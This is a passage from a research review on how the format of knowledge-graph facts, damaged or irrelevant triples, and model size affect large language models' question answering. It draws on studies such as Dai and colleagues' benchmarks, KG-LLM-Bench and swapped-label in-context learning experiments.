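The scores may be low because the text left out or distorted some of the facts. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that write text from up to seven triples, and used two other language models to judge whether the text was faithful. The reported figures appear to be percentages of unfaithful texts, since they mostly rise as the task gets harder. Between one triple and five, one judge's figure rose from 4.6 to 30.9 for T5-Large, an older model, and from 2.0 to 5.3 for the newer Gemma-4-31B. If MVP was about as reliable as T5-Large, it probably made mistakes in describing many subgraphs of 20 triples.

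But the gap was almost as wide when the prompt contained only the reasoning path. ChatGPT scored 50.80 on LC-QuAD 2.0 with triples, 23.28 with sentences made by fixed rules and 21.12 with prose. Many of these paths have only a few triples, and T5-Large's error rate for two triples was at most 12.6. Fixed rules should preserve every fact. Either the conversion was far worse than these rates suggest, or something else about the sentences made them harder to use.

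Dai and colleagues' second test used DocRED, a collection of 5,053 Wikipedia documents with hand-annotated triples, so it needed no conversion into text. They chose 800 documents, put the triples into question templates and had ChatGPT reword the questions. Each model answered once from the original document and once from that document's triples in random order. The scores below come from the first version of the study, with two later values in brackets.

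| Steps in the question | Input | ChatGPT | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Document | 25.25 (later 55.25) | 27.62 | 14.88 |
| One | Triples | 73.38 | 60.13 (later 73.26) | 50.13 |
| Two | Document | 14.25 | 15.37 | 9.50 |
| Two | Triples | 19.88 | 16.38 | 11.00 |
| Three | Document | 14.00 | 13.87 | 8.63 |
| Three | Triples | 18.25 | 14.75 | 10.50 |

ChatGPT's one-step score from documents, which matters most here, is 25.25 in the early versions and 55.25 in the later one. The change cuts the advantage of triples from 48 points to 18. Only one digit differs, which suggests a typing error, but it isn't clear from the other scores which value is right. The lower value fits the results on longer questions, where ChatGPT and Vicuna 13B score about the same from documents, but the higher value came later and is more likely to be a deliberate correction.

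Even 18 points is far more than chance would produce with 800 questions, so faulty conversion can't be the whole explanation. But if the later value is right, ChatGPT could use well-written text much better than the prose results suggested, and poor conversion probably caused much of the gap on LC-QuAD 2.0.

The DocRED test also favours triples for reasons that have little to do with format. A document contains many details that the triples leave out. Annotators had already extracted the facts in the triples, some of which a reader of the document has to piece together from several sentences. The questions were also built from the triples. For example, one question is when Gaozong, a Chinese emperor, died, and the matching triple gives 1187 next to "date of death".

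For questions with two or three steps, the advantage of triples shrinks to 4 to 6 points for ChatGPT and less than 2 for the Vicunas. The answer key may partly explain the low scores in both formats. One two-step question asks which administrative entities are in the same larger entity as Lin'an. The larger entity is China, but the only accepted answer is Bianjing, so a model that named another Chinese city would be marked wrong.

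*Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) also found, in tests with GPT-3.5, that triples suited simple one-step questions best. In one of its examples, the model answered a common-sense question correctly when given sentences but incorrectly when given triples.

A complete and correct list of triples can still mislead a model. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) asked Llama 2 7B whether one argument supports or counters another, with and without a graph that people drew to explain the answer. Across 554 answers, the graph corrected 68 and made 50 correct ones wrong, a net gain small enough to be due to chance. The test didn't include a version with the graph written as sentences, so it doesn't show whether another format would have done better.

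### What attention to the answer shows

Dai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the attention weights of the two Vicuna models. When a language model produces its next word, it gives each earlier piece of text an attention weight, which determines how much information it takes from that piece. They measured the weights at the colon that ends the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. They added up the weights in the final layer, converted them into shares of the total and averaged the share for each place where the correct answer appeared.

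| Questions | Prompt contains | 7B, prose | 7B, triples | 13B, prose | 13B, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQAPro | One format | 2.46% | 3.80% | 2.78% | 4.69% |
| KQAPro | Both formats | 1.12% | 1.31% | 1.62% | 2.72% |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | One format | 2.08% | 2.67% | 2.10% | 3.78% |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Both formats | 0.89% | 2.38% | 1.40% | 2.57% |

The answer received more attention in triples than in prose in all eight comparisons. When the prompt contains only one format, the length of the text could explain this, because a longer text divides the attention among more words. The prompts with both formats rule out that explanation, and the answer still received more attention in triples, though only slightly more for the 7B model on KQAPro.

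High attention does not prove that the model used the answer. The measurement covers only the final layer, and the model may already have moved the information to other positions in earlier layers. Adding up the weights also ignores what each part of the layer does with the information it receives. A better test would be to change Toronto to Montreal in the triple and check whether the model's answer changes. Dai and colleagues did not measure attention in damaged graphs, so it is unknown whether a false answer in a triple receives as much attention as a true one.

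They also asked ChatGPT which format it would choose for a factual question, and it chose triples. Its reply is weak evidence, because a model's description of how it reads a prompt can be wrong.

### Order, groups and relevance scores

Dai and colleagues trained a small model to score each triple's relevance to the question from 0 to 1, then used the scores to format the list of triples in three ways. Grouping sorts the triples under three headings, with cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.8. Ranking puts the most relevant triples first and leaves out the scores. Scoring prints each triple's score after it, for example 0.9981 after the triple that names Gehry as the DZ Bank building's architect.

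| Questions | Model | Shuffled | Grouping | Ranking | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | ChatGPT | 50.60 | 48.71 | 50.01 | 52.48 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Vicuna 13B | 42.98 | 45.10 | 45.13 | 42.57 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Vicuna 7B | 32.84 | 33.49 | 35.72 | 26.14 |
| KQAPro | ChatGPT | 54.03 | 50.25 | 52.29 | 54.03 |
| KQAPro | Vicuna 13B | 32.75 | 36.05 | 37.64 | 35.12 |
| KQAPro | Vicuna 7B | 27.63 | 27.74 | 31.32 | 24.92 |

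Ranking raised the scores of both Vicuna models by 2 to 5 points but did not help ChatGPT. Including the ranking scores in the prompt lowered Vicuna 7B's accuracy by almost 7 points on LC-QuAD 2.0, perhaps because it handled the extra numbers poorly. Dai and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT does better with scores, but it improved by 1.9 points on one question set and did not improve on the other.

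Newer models seem to depend less on the order of the triples. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* compared five orders, including a random one and one that put the reasoning path first. The effect, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.006 with 50 triples and −0.005 with 200, too small to matter.

Relevance scores can also give false triples in an unreliable graph a high rating. For example, the false triple (Frank Gehry, place of birth, Los Angeles) is as relevant to a question about his birthplace as the true one, so it would probably get a high score too. An earlier version of the prompt called the number a "confidence score" of relevance, which a model could easily treat as confidence that the fact is true.

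### Structured formats and model size

*KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) compared five formats on seven models. The formats were a list of triples, JSON, YAML, which resembles JSON but uses indentation instead of brackets, and two formats from web standards, Turtle and JSON-LD. Each prompt contained 200 triples about countries, and the models had to check whether a triple was present, count relations, find the best-connected entity or trace the shortest path between two entities. The table shows percentage scores for the two model families with more than one size.

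| Model | Triples | JSON | YAML | Turtle | JSON-LD | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 25.6 | 26.2 | 17.8 | 18.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.0 | 46.0 | 43.4 | 32.6 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 41.2 | 42.8 | 40.0 | 34.4 | 32.4 | 10.4 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 45.0 | 47.4 | 42.8 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 4.6 |

The choice of format made twice as much difference to the larger Llama as to the smaller one. In the Nova family, however, the model presumed to be larger was less affected. Markowitz and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the countries invented names.

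Much of the difference between the Nova models comes from the shortest-path task. Nova Pro solved 50% of these problems with Turtle and 15% with a list of triples, while Nova Lite solved almost none in any format. Without that task, the gap between the best and worst formats is 11 points for Nova Pro and 13 for Nova Lite. Llama 3.3 70B scored close to zero on the same task, partly because its answers didn't follow the required layout. Under more lenient scoring, it did very well with Turtle and JSON-LD. So the results don't show that larger models are generally more or less sensitive to format.

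Turtle and JSON-LD had the lowest averages across the seven models, but each was the best format for at least one model. Both use codes for entities and relations, so a model has to look up that R4, for example, means "capital of". JSON and the list of triples averaged within a point of each other. The published sample prompts swap the descriptions of these two formats, so if the tests used the same prompts, that small difference means little.

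*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction* also links poor results to codes. It tested seven formats on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On one-step questions, the best and worst formats differed by 0.234, and scores were higher when the format gave relations readable names than when it gave only Wikidata codes such as P17. The "prose" format was little more than triples without brackets, so the results don't show how well fluent prose would work.

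On three-step questions, the gap between formats was only 0.036. But those questions came from a different dataset, in which only 16 of 43 subgraphs contained the answer. For the other 27, a better format couldn't reveal the answer because it was missing from the prompt.

The gap between formats was also 2.6 times larger for the mid-tier models than for the frontier models. This suggests that more capable models handle awkward formats better, but the developers haven't published the models' sizes, so we can't tell whether larger models do.

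### Format and damage together

If the damage test had used prose instead of triples, its result for model size would probably be quite different. On LC-QuAD 2.0, prose raised ChatGPT's score only 1.5 points above its closed-book score, so its large absolute drop would almost disappear unless false prose pushed it well below the closed-book score.

Their test of irrelevant facts did cover every format. The next table shows how KQAPro scores changed when the subgraph grew from the reasoning path alone to its largest size.

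| Format | ChatGPT | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | +4.70 | −3.94 | +4.53 |
| Joined paths | +3.41 | +0.84 | +3.61 |
| Rule-made sentences | −12.33 | −3.58 | −1.96 |
| Model-written prose | −9.95 | −4.28 | −3.39 |

ChatGPT gained the most from the added facts when they were given as triples, but lost the most when they were given as either kind of text. Its higher starting score doesn't fully explain the loss, because with rule-made sentences the relative drop also rises with model size, from 16% for Vicuna 7B to 19% for Vicuna 13B and 35% for ChatGPT. The format therefore changed which model's score fell most with irrelevant facts. However, no change on LC-QuAD 2.0 exceeded 5 points in any format, and the rules may just have produced worse text from larger subgraphs.

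In at least one reported case, rewording a false fact changed a model's judgement of it. *OMNIA* (2026), which uses language models to check candidate triples, describes a model that classified a false triple as true only after it was rewritten as the sentence "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree". Pistachios belong to the cashew family. Triples gave better results overall on that dataset, but the model was judging facts rather than answering questions from them.

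It is unclear whether anyone has tested format, damage and model size together. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction* replaced whole subgraphs with wrong ones, but only in its prose format. A suitable test would damage the triples first, then write the same damaged facts in each format and give them to several sizes of one model family. If a language model writes the prose, someone would need to check that each error is still in the text, because the model may correct it, as Llama 4 Scout did with the date of a battle.

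### Choosing a format

For questions that look up one or a few facts, a plain list of triples with readable names is a sensible starting point. It also uses fewer tokens than JSON formats, as the 200-triple subgraphs that Markowitz and colleagues used took about 2,600 tokens as a list, 4,500 as JSON and 13,500 as JSON-LD.

Grouping the facts by entity, as the JSON format did, may help with counting. When models had to count an entity's relations of one type, JSON raised the average score from 44% to 48%. But across all formats, accuracy was over 80% when the answer was one and around 10% when it was more than four, so it is safer to have a program do the counting.

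A developer who prefers prose should check a sample of the converted texts against the triples, especially if an older model wrote them. Reordering the triples takes little effort and may help a small or older model. Developers should test printed relevance scores on the chosen model before using them.

If the graph is unreliable, the instruction that accompanies it may matter more than its format. When *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction* gave models the subgraph for a different question, they scored 0.005 if told to use only the provided facts and 0.231 if also allowed to use their own knowledge. The exact difference is uncertain because the two instructions led to differently formatted answers, which the scoring program did not treat equally. The score under the strict instruction was low largely because models declined to answer. Declining may be right for a medical or legal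 service, but a general chatbot might do better with the permissive instruction.

The best format for a clean graph may not be the best for a damaged one. A developer can test the two or three most promising formats on the same questions, using a graph with realistic errors and gaps, and compare each format's score with the closed-book score.

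## Why a larger model might be more affected, or less

Dai and colleagues reported that larger models lose more accuracy when the graph gets worse, but proposed no mechanism. Research on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, suggests two possibilities. Larger models may rely more on the prompt, even when it is wrong, and they may respond to more of its details, including useless ones. But larger models have also learned more facts and are often better at finding the relevant ones in a prompt, which should make them less affected. The models in a comparison usually differ in training as well as size, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from training.

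### Larger models may rely more on the prompt

If a model gives more weight to its prompt and less to what it learned in training, a false triple will change more of its answers. The best-known evidence that larger models do this comes from tests with deliberately wrong examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested models on six two-label tasks, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Every prompt contained 16 examples of each label. The researchers swapped the labels on a growing share of the examples, so that a positive review was labelled "negative", and scored the model's answers against the true labels.

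Suppose a model scores 80% with correctly labeled examples. If it ignores the examples and relies on what it learned about reviews in training, it will still score 80% when all the example labels are swapped. If it follows the swapped labels perfectly, it will score 20%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models' scores stayed fairly flat and often remained at or above 50%, the score expected from guessing.

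In a second test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so a model had to learn from the examples what each word stood for. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM did no better than guessing with 8 or 62 billion parameters but clearly better with 540 billion. The larger models thus learned more from the prompt, whether or not it agreed with their training.

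The evidence about size is weaker than the paper's title suggests. OpenAI had not published the sizes of several of the models, including text-davinci-002, so Wei and colleagues assumed their order by size. They classed the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, as "small" because it behaved like the small models, with its score falling only to the level of guessing. This makes the conclusion partly circular. PaLM is a cleaner comparison because its three versions had the same training data and differed only in size. With all labels swapped, PaLM's lowest score was 31%.

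### What later tests confirmed and disputed

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the swapped-label test on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used five tasks, 1,000 test prompts per task and five random seeds. The larger models again did better with correct examples, but their performance fell more as the share of wrong labels rose.

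Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the sharp division between large and small models. They tested Llama and Falcon models with every number of examples that fit in the prompt. Small models also shifted towards the swapped labels, and no model fully overrode what it had learned in training. Even with the longest prompts, predictions remained less certain with swapped labels than with correct ones.

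They did find that larger models react more strongly to random labels. They measured how much the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label fell, rather than counting right answers. When Llama 2 sorted news articles by topic, the fall was 0.53 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.80 for the 70-billion-parameter version. If these are natural logarithms, the probability typically dropped to about 59% of its earlier level for the small model and 45% for the large one. The 70-billion model's fall was larger on eight of nine tasks and equal on the other, and the same pattern held for Falcon 40B and Falcon 7B. On some of these tasks, though, the models barely beat guessing even with correct labels, so they had little performance to lose.

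In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) ran the test on eight open models, all small by current standards, with up to eight examples per prompt. The table gives accuracy with eight examples, averaged over the study's eight tasks. The drops are calculated from unrounded averages.

| Model | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 66.9% | 51.5% | 15.4 |
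| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.3% | 53.8% | 17.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.5% | 67.4% | 12.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3% | 53.6% | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.4% | 60.0% | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 79.3% | 52.8% | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 79.7% | 47.2% | 32.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.4% | 59.6% | 24.8 |

The three models below 7 billion parameters lost 12 to 17 points, and the others lost 25 to 32. The larger models also lost a greater share of their starting scores, 29% to 41% compared with 15% to 24%, so higher starting scores don't explain the difference. But the drop did not rise steadily with size within the Gemma family, and from 7 billion parameters upwards it was only weakly related to size. Gemma 3 12B even ended up with a lower score than Gemma 3 4B.

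Krishna Kumar concludes instead that size made no difference in this range. That conclusion is based on a measure that counts answers matching both the true label and the swapped one, but no answer can match both.

In some settings, small models can follow the prompt even when it contradicts their earlier training. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models of about 1 billion parameters learned a reversed rule on tasks that depend on understanding information in the prompt. Some of these models depart from the transformer, the standard design for language models.

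Larger models don't always follow the prompt more closely. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, collected tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one task, the prompt asks for a famous quotation with a different last word, and larger models were more likely to give the usual ending from memory. Some of the contest's trends reversed when researchers tested still larger models, so a trend over three or four sizes may not continue.

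If larger models rely more on the prompt, they should adopt more false triples, but also accept more true triples that correct their own mistakes. To test the first prediction, a researcher could take several sizes of one model family, choose questions that every size answers correctly without a graph, and add to each prompt a false triple that contradicts the right answer. If the share of answers that follow the false triple does not rise with size, the explanation is wrong, at least for that family. The order of the triples should be random, because Kossen and colleagues found that examples near the end of the prompt carry more weight.

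### Larger models may respond to more features

Shi and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why larger models might be easier to mislead. They study two simplified transformers, small enough that the best possible solution can be worked out exactly. In both, extra size lets the model respond to more features of its input, which helps if those features matter to the task but otherwise mainly adds noise.

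In one setting, the task is linear regression. Each example has an input *x*, a list of numbers, and a label *y*, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights differ from task to task, and the model has to infer them from *M* examples before it predicts the label for a new input *x*ₙ. The simplified transformer has one layer, and its prediction is

(1/*M*) × sum of *yᵢ* (*xᵢ*ᵀ*U* *x*ₙ).

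The term in brackets measures how similar an example's input is to the new input, so labels from similar examples count more. The matrix *U* holds what the model learned in training. Its rank, *r*, is the number of independent directions in which the model can compare inputs. Shi and colleagues use *r* to represent model size.

They prove that the best model of rank *r* keeps only the *r* directions in which inputs vary most. A larger model keeps the same directions and adds less important ones. In a film review, an important direction might correspond to words such as "positive" and "negative", and a less important one to words such as "even" and "just".

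Let *S* be the strength of the signal in the directions the model covers, *R* the strength in those it ignores, and *σ*² the variance of the noise in the example labels. If the training prompts were long, the average squared error is approximately

*R* + [(*r* + 1)*S* + *rR* + *rσ*²] / *M*.

A larger model misses less of the signal, so *R* falls. But the terms multiplied by *r* grow, because every extra direction lets in more noise. Suppose a model of rank 4 covers half of a signal with total strength 2, and a model of rank 12 covers all of it. With 32 examples, the formula gives these errors:

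| Label noise *σ*² | Rank 4 | Rank 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 2.31 |

The larger model does better with clean labels, deteriorates faster and falls behind once the noise variance passes about 1.9. This resembles the pattern in the corruption table, where ChatGPT started highest and lost the most. With different numbers, however, the larger model could stay ahead throughout. It always does worse if the smaller one already covers the whole signal. Going from rank *r* to a higher rank *r*′ then adds an error of about

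(*r*′ − *r*)(*S* + *σ*²) / *M*.

Part of this remains when every label is correct, because a limited sample of examples is never perfectly representative.

The other setting is sparse parity, which needs a more complex model. Each input has hidden features, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them. Most training tasks use a pair from a small set of important features. The model has two layers, and its size is the number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that each compare pieces of the input in their own way.

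When tasks with unimportant features are rare enough in training, the smaller model's heads are exactly a subset of the larger one's. In an example with eight features, two of them important, the smaller model has four heads and the larger has eight. Both detect the useful signal in a task about the important features, but the average squared size of the noise is twice as large in the larger model as in the smaller one.

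According to Shi and colleagues, larger models are less robust than smaller ones only if both training and the prompt contain noise. If training did not teach the larger model any useless features, it should be as robust as the smaller one. Differences in training data could therefore create or remove what looks like an effect of model size.

They also looked for this behaviour in real models. They joined a sentence from a film review to an irrelevant sentence from a maths problem and measured attention in the final layer on 100 prompts. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the review, while Llama 2 70B attended to both sentences. This is weak support for the theory, because the test compares only two models and measures attention, not answers.

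### Why noisy examples are not false triples

In the theory and the swapped-label tests, the model has to work out the task's general rule from many examples. Random errors in labels partly cancel out over those examples, which is why the formula divides the noise by *M*. But a triple states a single fact. If the prompt gives Los Angeles as Frank Gehry's birthplace, 20 correct triples about his buildings don't cancel that error.

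On the other hand, a single wrong example has little effect, and false facts usually appear in the prompt only once or twice. In Krishna Kumar's results, one example with a swapped label lowered Gemma 3 12B's average accuracy by 1.5 points compared with one correct example, while eight lowered it by 24.8. The larger model's sensitivity in these tests seems to come from multiple examples that consistently follow the same wrong rule. A damaged graph could have a similar effect if a faulty import made the same mistake in hundreds of entries, but random replacement would not.

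The simplified transformers also can't rely on memorised facts, because the regression weights are new for every task. A real model may have memorised that Gehry was born in Toronto, and a larger one is more likely to have done so. The theory leaves out this advantage, so it can't predict whether a larger model does worse overall with false triples.

The idea that larger models respond to more features applies more directly to irrelevant facts. If so, adding such facts while keeping the reasoning path intact should lower larger models' scores more than smaller models'. The results so far don't show this consistently. On KQAPro, for example, ChatGPT's score rose when Dai and colleagues added neighbouring facts as triples.

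Researchers could test the theory more directly by training small models of several sizes from scratch on artificial graphs. In one version of the training data, some relations would be useless for every question, and in another, every relation would sometimes matter. If the larger models were equally easy to distract after both kinds of training, the theory's explanation of the gap would be wrong.

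### Recall, selection and detection of errors

Better recall helps most when the graph lacks a fact. The graphs that Qian and colleagues extracted from GPT-3.5's own answers contained 467 triples on average, compared with 276 for MPT-7B, which gives a sense of how much models differ in what they know.

In both ClashEval and the tests by Qian and colleagues, models were more likely to abandon answers to which they had assigned a low probability. If larger models assign higher probabilities to facts learned in training, false information in the prompt should change their answers about those facts less often. This effect would counteract heavier reliance on the prompt, and which of the two is stronger could differ from fact to fact. For example, a false birthplace in the prompt might change a large model's answer about an obscure architect but not about Gehry.

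Replacing the names in the graph with numbers, as Zhou and colleagues did, would test how much recall contributes. If recall explains why the larger Qwen model lost less in MissDiag, its advantage should disappear without the names.

Better selection should help when the relevant triples are hard to find among many others. Kossen and colleagues provide some evidence that larger models learn more from a prompt even when they can't rely on recall. They gave models private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked who had written each one. The messages had never been public, so the models had to learn both writing styles from the examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose with model size in the Llama 2 family.

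But a model that makes better use of a complete graph also has more points to lose when the graph is damaged.

A test of selection should keep the reasoning path in the prompt, gradually add distractors, and use questions that no model can answer from memory. If the larger models' scores fall as fast as the smaller ones', the larger models are no better at selecting facts. Being good at selection doesn't protect a model against a false triple that fits the question, because a model that is good at finding the birthplace triple will find a false one just as easily.

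Detecting inconsistency could protect a model from some false facts, such as two different birthplaces for Gehry or a lake named as an architect, but only if the model acts on what it detects. The larger models that Kochelka and colleagues tested were better at classifying false triples, but they still repeated them faithfully when asked to put them into words.

A test could separate detecting inconsistencies from recalling facts by using invented entities and making half of the false triples contradict another triple in the prompt. The other half would be consistent with the rest of the prompt. A model that detects inconsistencies should do better on the contradictory half. If that gap does not widen with model size, better detection can't explain why larger models are more robust.

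### Training differences that look like effects of size

In the swapped-label tests, models of the same size but with different training often behave very differently. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions. PaLM's score fell as low as 31% with swapped labels, but Wei and colleagues found that no Flan-PaLM model fell clearly below 50%. In Krishna Kumar's results, instruction tuning also reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average drop from 32 to 26 points.

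In the test with meaningless labels, instruction tuning improved PaLM 8B's score nearly as much as making the model almost eight times larger. The instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM 8B, scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM 8B and almost caught up with PaLM 62B.

ChatGPT and Vicuna differ in much more than size. OpenAI trained ChatGPT using human ratings, while Vicuna's developers trained Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Dai and colleagues suggest that training data and model structure explain why the two respond differently to the order of triples and to relevance scores. The same differences could explain why ChatGPT lost more in the damage test.

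Comparisons between commercial and open models have a similar problem. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found that the two groups behaved differently when the prompt contradicted their knowledge. Commercial models are usually presumed to be larger, so a difference in training can easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

The instruction and the task also have to stay the same when comparing models of different sizes. In the same paper, models followed the prompt almost every time when asked to answer from it, but only 6% to 71% of the time when asked to use their own knowledge. *Task Matters* found that a contradiction does little harm in tasks that need little knowledge but a lot in tasks that depend on it. If two models interpret an instruction differently, one may answer from the prompt while the other answers from its own knowledge.

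A researcher could separate the effects of training and size by testing the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model at several sizes. If training accounts for the larger losses, the two versions should differ at each size, but neither should show a trend with size. If both versions showed a steady trend across several model families, training alone would be unlikely to explain it.

### What each explanation predicts for a damaged graph

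Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same model, and their effects may cancel out in an average score. Tests that mix missing, false and irrelevant facts are therefore poorly suited to telling the mechanisms apart. The table assumes that the models receive the same prompts and, except in the last row, have the same training.

| Explanation | Missing facts | False facts | Irrelevant facts |
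|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models rely more on the prompt | They fill fewer gaps from memory than their knowledge would allow | They adopt more false triples, and also accept more true corrections | No clear difference if the reasoning path is intact |
| Larger models respond to more features | No direct prediction | They lose more, if false triples act like noisy examples | They lose more, especially if training taught them useless features |
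| Larger models recall more | They lose less on public facts, with no advantage on private ones | They keep a larger share of the answers they knew, mainly about well-known entities | They lose less on questions they can answer without the graph |
| Larger models select facts better | They lose less if other triples support the answer, but may lose more points if none do | No protection if the false triple fits the question | They lose less, and the advantage grows with the number of distractors |
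| Larger models detect inconsistency better | No direct prediction | They lose less when triples are absurd or contradict each other, but not when errors are plausible | No direct prediction |
| Training differs between the models | Losses depend on how readily training makes a model decline or guess | Losses depend on how strictly a model follows instructions | Losses depend on how much practice a model has had with cluttered prompts |
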